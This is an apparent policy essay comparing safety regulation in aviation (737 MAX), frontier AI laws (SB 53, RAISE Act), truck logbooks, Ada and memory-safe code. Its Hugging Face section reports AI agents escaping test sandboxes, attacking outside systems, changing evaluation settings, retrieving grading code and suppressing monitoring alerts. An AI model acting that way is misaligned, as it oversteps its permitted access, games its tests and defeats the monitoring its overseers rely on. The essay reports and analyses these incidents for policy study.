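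Official accounts differ on whether Boeing reconsidered the hazard. According to the NTSB, pilots assessed the new version in a simulator and Boeing concluded that the ratings should stay the same. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that Boeing "failed to reevaluate the system" or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Both accounts could be partly right, because Boeing could have run a new simulator session without doing a new analysis of failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents, and that some it submitted to the FAA did not describe the extension to lower speeds.

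The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A hazard rated "major" needs much less protection, so that rating made it easier to accept a design that relied on one sensor. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing did not change the design. Boeing's chief engineer on the project approved the 2016 extension and later told the House committee that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

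Hours after Boeing's managers approved the extension, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the extension. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

### Four seconds to react

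FAA guidance on test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Boeing made the same four-second assumption when it designed MCAS. In that time, a false activation would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The guidance was for test pilots, who know what fault is coming and how to respond. The three-second allowance dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events they expected.

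In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and according to the House committee, no rule required it to.

The Ethiopian crew faced difficulties besides speed. They appear to have used the correct switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor, but the nose was already too far down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor later seems to have come back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

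### Was the 737 MAX compliant?

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and the NTSB agreed. The House committee concluded that if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months, the rules were at fault. In May 2019, the FAA's acting head acknowledged that MCAS should have been classified as safety-critical.

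The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for approving a changed design. But the procedure focused on individual changes and did not adequately address their effects on the whole aircraft. The team also found lapses, such as Boeing's failure to assess MCAS against an existing rule on designing equipment that crews can use safely.

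MCAS seems to have responded to a high sensor reading much as Boeing's detailed specification intended, so the crashes do not show that DO-178C fails to catch coding errors. Boeing also had a broader requirement that MCAS should not interfere with the pilot's ability to recover from a dive, and the committee concluded that MCAS violated it. Engineers could have discovered the violation before the crashes by testing MCAS with a false reading and all the alarms it triggered.

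A different fault on the 737 MAX was closer to the kind that DO-178C is designed to prevent. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because the display software activated it only for airlines that had bought an optional gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but continued to deliver aircraft without a working alert.

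The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and normally activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), outside experts who reviewed the redesign for the agency asked Boeing to check its analysis of individual failures against an assessment that started from the whole aircraft.

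### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Most of Boeing's engineers don't need a state licence because of the industrial exemption, but aviation has its own personnel requirement. The FAA authorises some company employees to decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

Most aviation authorities delegate work in this way because manufacturers have far more specialists. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA first delegated approval of about 40 per cent of the 737 MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably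 have led to a safer MCAS, though it did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Company procedures also made it harder to speak to the FAA. Employees had to try to resolve concerns inside Boeing first, and had to submit a summary of any technical conversation they had with the FAA.

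The House committee documented four cases in which authorised employees did not pass on important information to the FAA. In June 2016, after a test flight, one of them raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the employee did not report them to the FAA. Not all of the four omissions broke FAA rules.

These employees already had some of the independence that Sharma hopes a licence would give AI engineers. They had technical expertise, a formal duty to the FAA and the power to withhold approval. But they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, and their warnings could fail to reach anyone outside the company. FAA staff also had complaints about their own managers. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety employees, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns.

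### The 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Companies may not stop these employees from contacting the FAA directly, and the law provides penalties for managers at makers of large airliners who interfere with the employees' work. Later legislation also required yearly training for these employees, according to FAA testimony to the House transportation committee.

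The law changed the process too. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before delegating the safety review. If this rule had applied to MCAS and the FAA had recognised MCAS as critical, the FAA would itself have had to examine the four-second assumption.

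Large manufacturers must also adopt a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for reporting hazards, assessing them, acting on them and checking that the action worked. The system must let employees report problems confidentially. It is meant partly to catch problems that no specific rule covers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended such a system as one way to make safety engineers independent of the team that designs the aircraft. Some people now want AI developers to adopt something similar.

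The FAA issued the rule on these systems in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. Boeing had already started such a system voluntarily. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that many Boeing employees found the system's procedures confusing. It also found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA, but that managers could still influence those employees' pay and risk of losing their jobs.

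A month before that report, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died. The NTSB later judged Boeing's voluntary safety management system inadequate. The accident involved factory work, so it provides little evidence about whether the new law has improved software certification.

Fatal crashes, like building collapses, are too rare to settle that question soon. The FAA could learn more from how often its own engineers reject a manufacturer's assumptions, or how often authorised employees bring concerns directly to the agency.

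Airlines have had to run safety management systems for longer, and the FAA has struggled to check them. In February 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 for improving its reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). In the same audit, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly.

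## California's frontier AI law and the OpenAI lawsuit

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically about the safety of frontier AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the aircraft software standard DO-178C, SB 53 is a process requirement, but it leaves far more to the company. It lists topics that a developer must write about and lets the developer decide what to promise on each.

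When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, it instead used older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The legislature wrote that it intended to "create more transparency", and that safety would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

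Much of the law depends on its definition of a catastrophic risk. It defines one as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

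California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

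Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

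Developers have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident". If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. An incident counts if someone is killed or injured because a model escapes control, is stolen or is tampered with, or if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. It also counts if a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

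The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the section would probably not have covered the conversations with METR at issue in Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

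A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and the share is far smaller for OpenAI or Google.

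### Companies choose what to promise

SB 53 makes a company's promises binding but doesn't set their content, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. Suppose a company addresses the risk that a model escapes from a test by promising that a person will watch every test of a model that can hack, and will stop the test within ten minutes of an alert. If stopping a test takes half an hour, the company has broken its framework. Another company that promised only "monitoring appropriate to the level of risk" could take two days and still argue that it had judged the risk to be low.

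Companies do face some pressure in the other direction. A company cannot legally leave out a required topic or lie about following its framework, and customers and journalists can compare its framework with those of its rivals. But California has inspectors for workplaces and none for AI developers, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill before they passed it. Unless an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong, the state will have trouble finding out whether a company follows its framework.

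Letting companies decide the content is easier to defend while experts disagree about it. A developer also knows its own hazards better than the state does, as do employers under California's workplace safety programmes. But there are only a few large frontier developers and they do similar work, so the state could write common rules for them much more easily than for workplaces as numerous and varied as bakeries and foundries. It might start with rules on how tests are monitored, because experts disagree less about that than about how much evidence of safety is enough for release.

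### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The ban would have let the state overrule a company's judgement about a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the rest close to SB 53.

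| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Who writes the framework | The company | The company |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
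| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's new office may matter more than its higher fines, because the office's staff will be responsible for overseeing these companies. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that companies are required to report.

### How good the frameworks are

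Most leading developers had published frameworks before any law required them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or stated the capability level at which it would pause development.

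These scores date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they can't be used to judge whether the law improved the documents. They also measure only what companies wrote, and a company's practices may be more or less careful than its framework.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that this rating required extra safeguards to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier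 safety laws, including SB 53".

Either reading may be right, but the dispute shows one difficulty of enforcing a text that the company wrote. OpenAI can try to settle an argument about its framework by explaining what it meant, which Boeing could not do with DO-178C. OpenAI can also rewrite an inconvenient sentence before the next release.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the danger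 of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not stop its rivals. But a promise to pause was useful mainly because it would bind the company when pausing was expensive. SB 53 could not have preserved the promise, because the law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic had also written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so California might not have been able to enforce the promise even while it was in effect. A law that required every large developer to pause at the same point would address much of the objection about competitors, but neither California nor New York has passed one.

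### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cybersecurity tasks. It ran many copies as agents and meant to isolate each one in a sandbox with no access to the public internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

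METR reported in August that the roughly 700 agents that took part seemed to be trying more to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation than to steal the answers. That makes the attack look like an extreme form of gaming a test, but Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion regardless of the agents' aim.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to the state's complaint as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That averages about five a minute. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

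OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In early October it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

Other developers have had incidents too. Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health database and tried to hack a university library, and that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

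### Which commitments applied in July

The most important commitment was the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow it. California alleges that the framework called for continuous and robust monitoring and that OpenAI did not carry it out. The monitoring clearly failed, since an attack of that size went on for days and the victim had to report it. But this failure didn't necessarily breach the framework, which might not have required that monitoring for those models at that stage.

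In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tied most of its safeguards to deployment, which includes some internal use. It required safeguards during development only for models at the highest risk level, "critical". If the relevant wording was the same in July 2026, OpenAI could argue that testing unreleased models was development and that these models were below the critical level. California could reply that running hundreds of capable agents at once is internal use in the ordinary sense. SB 53 also requires a framework to address risks from internal use, so a framework that left out such tests might not comply with the law.

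OpenAI had also made promises to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Such a committee could examine a model before release without seeing how engineers had set up an earlier test.

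It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. No one is known to have been killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The most likely basis for requiring a report is the clause on models that deceive their developer. It may apply because the agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company that lost control of hundreds of agents during a cyberattack could therefore reasonably argue that it did not have to tell California.

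### What California alleges

By early September Bonta had opened a formal investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company's non-profit and for-profit arms, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

California's attorney general alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models while training and experimenting with them, relied on a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

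The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

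None of this has yet been proved in court. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because a loss of control could be anything from an agent reaching one forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face.

According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state is asking the court to forbid the practices it considers unfair and to order OpenAI to end the public nuisance. It also wants the company to repay money and give up profits gained through those practices, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Vinyas calls the requested orders somewhat underspecified and notes that some other states have asked for more definite steps, such as stopping development of new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. If the court only orders OpenAI to test safely, someone will still have to decide what safe testing requires.

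### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and Vinyas's summary lists only those two legal bases. The absence of SB 53 is surprising at first, because the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework, a failure SB 53 penalizes.

The most likely reason is that the older laws offer better remedies. SB 53 lets the attorney general recover a fine but does not provide for an order to change how a company tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue such an order and make a company return money, and nuisance law lets it order the company to remove the danger. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the civil penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though courts can count violations in other ways. The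 profits and the court order probably matter much more to both sides.

The older laws may also be easier to use. To win under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a clear promise in its framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. In an unfair competition case, the state can rely on a much wider range of public statements and argue that they were likely to deceive people. It can also argue that the testing was unfair even if OpenAI had never promised anything. For the nuisance claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered with the public's rights or property, but not that it created a risk of 50 deaths.

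Bonta may also lack the evidence for a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI withheld records, as he alleges, his office may not know which parts of the framework OpenAI's staff followed. He could ask to add the claim later. The non-profits could not seek penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

California can still use the framework as evidence of what OpenAI told the public. It could have used a voluntary framework the same way, because deceptive business statements were illegal long before SB 53. The law adds a requirement that large developers publish a framework, so they can't avoid this liability by promising nothing.

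### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

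The reports about Anthropic's model give some support to the point about other companies. They suggest that an order against one company would leave much of the danger in place, though they would not excuse OpenAI if it knew its test environment was unsafe.

OpenAI has changed some of its practices. The company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, according to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The company made these changes after a public embarrassment and during several state investigations, so there is little reason to credit SB 53 with them.

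### What a court could find out

The trial could produce the evidence missing from the debate about frameworks. OpenAI might have to hand over records of which alerts its systems raised in July, who saw them and what they did. If staff had a clear procedure for stopping a test and ignored it, the framework was not governing their work. If they followed it and the agents escaped anyway, better compliance would not have helped, because the procedure itself was inadequate.

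The court may never need to decide this. California could win on nuisance even if OpenAI kept every promise in its framework, and it could lose if a judge decides that nuisance law does not apply to software tests. The parties could also settle before anyone establishes what went wrong, as the companies did after the L'Ambiance Plaza collapse. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought the case was unlikely to move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during the case.

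Even a full judgment would cover only one company. It could show that a published framework failed to prevent this attack, but not how many other attacks such frameworks have prevented. Outsiders also cannot calculate a rate from the 80 losses of control, because they do not know how many tests OpenAI ran. A company that looks harder for escapes will find more of them, so a rival that recorded only five may just have worse monitoring.

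California could learn more by asking every large developer how many agents it tested, how many left their sandbox, and how long staff took to notice. SB 53 does not require companies to report those figures, but they could include them in the summaries of internal risk that they already send to the Office of Emergency Services.

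## Compulsory truck logbooks, the Ada language and memory-safe code

California lets AI developers choose the tools they use to test and monitor their models. A tool requirement removes that choice. Since 2017, US federal law has required most long-distance truck drivers to log their hours on an electronic device, and the US Defense Department once required programmers to write most of its software in a single language, Ada. Google voluntarily began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in languages that rule out certain bugs.

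### Electronic logbooks for truck drivers

Federal hours-of-service rules limit how long truck drivers can work before they must rest. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, so a driver who had gone over the limit could write down fewer hours. An electronic logging device (ELD) uses engine data to automatically record when the truck is moving. Drivers still manually enter whether they were resting or loading while the truck was stopped.

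The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) struggled for years to bring in such devices. A court struck down an earlier rule in 2011 after an association of independent drivers sued, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014). The final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), set design standards for the devices and included measures to protect drivers from harassment. It covered an estimated 3 million drivers, according to IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*, but exempted trucks with engines from before 2000.

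The FMCSA predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the agency estimated yearly costs of about $1.8 billion and benefits of about $3.0 billion. But the Department of Transportation said the net benefit would come largely from less paperwork. The predicted safety gain was small for a rule of this size, about one crash avoided each year for every 1,600 drivers.

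Enforcement began on 18 December 2017 and was light until 1 April 2018, when penalties for driving without an ELD went up. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) estimated the rule's effects by comparing smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited until the deadline, with a control group of eight large carriers. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

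Drivers' compliance with the hours limits clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' early account in MH&L News, reports intentional hours violations, such as a false log, in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the rule. That fell to 8.0 per cent under light enforcement and 6.0 per cent under strict enforcement. Inspections are infrequent, which may be why some drivers kept breaking the limit.

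Their driving got worse, however. The early account gives these changes between roughly the first eight months of 2017 and the same months of 2018, before any statistical adjustment:

| | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slightly down, possibly by chance |

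In the published study, unsafe driving violations rose by 26 per cent and hours violations fell by 43 per cent among carriers with one truck. Small carriers' crashes did not decrease and may have increased.

Scott and colleagues think drivers sped up to make up for lost time. Most long-distance drivers earn more by covering more miles. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, hiding the hour over the 11-hour driving limit. With an ELD, the driver has to average about 65 miles an hour instead of 60 to cover the same distance legally. Scott told FreightWaves (*Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*) that speeding tickets had gone up for "the smaller guys". Research also links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so driving faster could be more dangerous than driving an extra hour.

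The evidence that crashes rose is weaker than the evidence that drivers sped up. A busier freight market could have put more small carriers on the road in 2018. The researchers allowed for freight spending and the number of registered carriers and still found no improvement, but a boom might also have brought in inexperienced drivers. Their data ended less than nine months after the rule took effect, a short time to detect the modest fall that the FMCSA had predicted. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* later found that the government still could not confirm whether the rule had made the roads safer.

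The researchers suggested more flexible hours as one remedy. A large company can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver can collect a full one without waiting. A small company's driver often has to wait while the customer loads the truck, which uses up part of the working day. The ELD recorded the driver's hours more accurately but did not shorten the wait that gave the driver a reason to lie about them.

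### The Pentagon's compulsory programming language

The Defense Department required Ada as much to control costs as to improve safety. Its spending on computer systems rose by 51 per cent between 1968 and 1973, although hardware was getting much cheaper. By one widely cited estimate, its programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department requested, explains that in many cases only a system's original developer could maintain it.

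The department therefore commissioned Ada, a new language for embedded software, which runs inside equipment such as missiles and radar. Ada was also meant to make software more reliable. If an Ada program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, it detects the error and can switch to a backup procedure. A program in C, the main alternative, may carry on with whatever data is stored just past the end of the list. A 1983 policy required Ada for new mission-critical software, and a 1987 directive extended the requirement to most software the department bought or developed.

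A project needed a waiver from a very senior official to use a language other than Ada. It had to choose from an approved list and show that its choice would cost less over the life of the system. The department approved most requests, but it granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the review. By 1994 Ada accounted for a third of the mission-critical code in conventional programming languages, and C, which was never on the approved list, accounted for 22 per cent. Some of that code was older than the rule, but the National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on these projects.

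The waiver process also led some projects to use Ada where it was a poor choice. Managers feared asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they rejected useful tools for building screens and menus because those tools did not work with Ada. Full compliance might not have helped much. It would have produced more waiver requests, and the reviewers thought the officials in charge lacked the expertise to evaluate that many.

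### Did Ada reduce defects?

The best evidence in the National Research Council's review suggests that it did. The review compiled these figures for defects per thousand lines of code:

| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| NASA engineering software | 2.10 | – | – | 4.80 |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |
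| Embedded weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |

The first row comes from a 1995 study by Zeigler of one large project with more than a million lines in each language. Ada needed about 16 per cent more lines for the same feature, so counts per line make it look better than it is. After correcting for this, the C code still had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much. Zeigler also checked whether the C work was harder or the C programmers less able, and found no sign that either explained the gap.

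Other evidence was less favourable to Ada. In one set of telecommunications projects, C++ code had slightly fewer defects than Ada code. Boeing chose Ada for much of its 777 airliner, though no law required it, and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it. The reviewers warned that much of their data was proprietary, that studies counted lines of code and defects differently, and that companies might have reported only their better projects. The review committee also included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products.

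Ada may have helped partly by changing how people worked. The computer scientist Fred Brooks predicted in 1986 that its greatest contribution would be prompting employers to train programmers in modern software design. NASA's experience partly supports this. When its Fortran teams copied the way Ada teams reused code, they made similar savings in time and money. But Ada's defect rate stayed at less than half of Fortran's, so the language or something else about those projects probably mattered too. NASA and Zeigler both concluded that factors such as design and testing affected quality more than the choice of language did.

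### Why the department dropped the rule

By the 1990s, companies were writing far more software than the Pentagon, and very little of it was in Ada. Fewer than 5 per cent of American programmers used Ada. Commercial databases and networking products came with connections for C programs, while those for Ada often arrived months or years later and cost more. A Pentagon payroll system that had to use Ada therefore couldn't use many commercial products.

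The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and other combat software and dropping it elsewhere. Defence contractors wanted the freedom to choose a language for combat software too. The council replied that contractors could win a competition with cheap, fragile software, and that the Defense Department's managers often knew too little about software to reject it. It also advised the department either to spend about $15 million a year maintaining Ada's compilers (the programs that turn source code into working software), training and other support, or to drop the requirement entirely.

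The department went further than they had recommended. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), the assistant secretary responsible announced that he would end the mandate in favour of "an engineering approach", with Ada as one of the options. Projects no longer needed a waiver to use another language. Keller reported in a trade magazine that one Ada supplier thought the change could reduce the hostility many engineers felt towards a language they had been forced to use.

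### Memory-safe languages and Android

Ada's check on lists was an early protection against what programmers now call memory-safety bugs. Suppose a messaging app written in C sets aside room for a 100-character caption, and someone sends 150 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 50 characters overwrite whatever data comes next in memory. The app may just crash, but an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the phone. In another common bug, a program gives up a piece of memory and later uses it by mistake, when it already holds other data.

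Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust are designed to prevent both. Rust can replace C and C++ in the parts of an operating system that work closely with the hardware. Its compiler normally refuses to build a program that could use memory after giving it up. A Rust program that tries to write past the end of a list stops instead.

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google reported the results in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

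| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The totals fell this far even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, about 14 per cent of them remain after five years (e^(−5/2.5) = 0.135). A government could therefore get much of the benefit by requiring safe languages only for new code, which would spare companies the cost of rewriting their existing code. Rewriting is also getting easier. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential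 Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google used AI to replace an old image-processing library without slowing it down, though people still had to oversee the translation.

Google cautioned in 2022 that the correlation did not prove that the languages caused the fall. The company had also improved its automated testing and added other defences against memory bugs. But it noted that other projects with the same defences had not seen a similar change.

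Comparing the languages directly gives stronger evidence. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. One bug is too few for a precise rate, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if it contained five more, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, less than 1/800 of the rate for C and C++.

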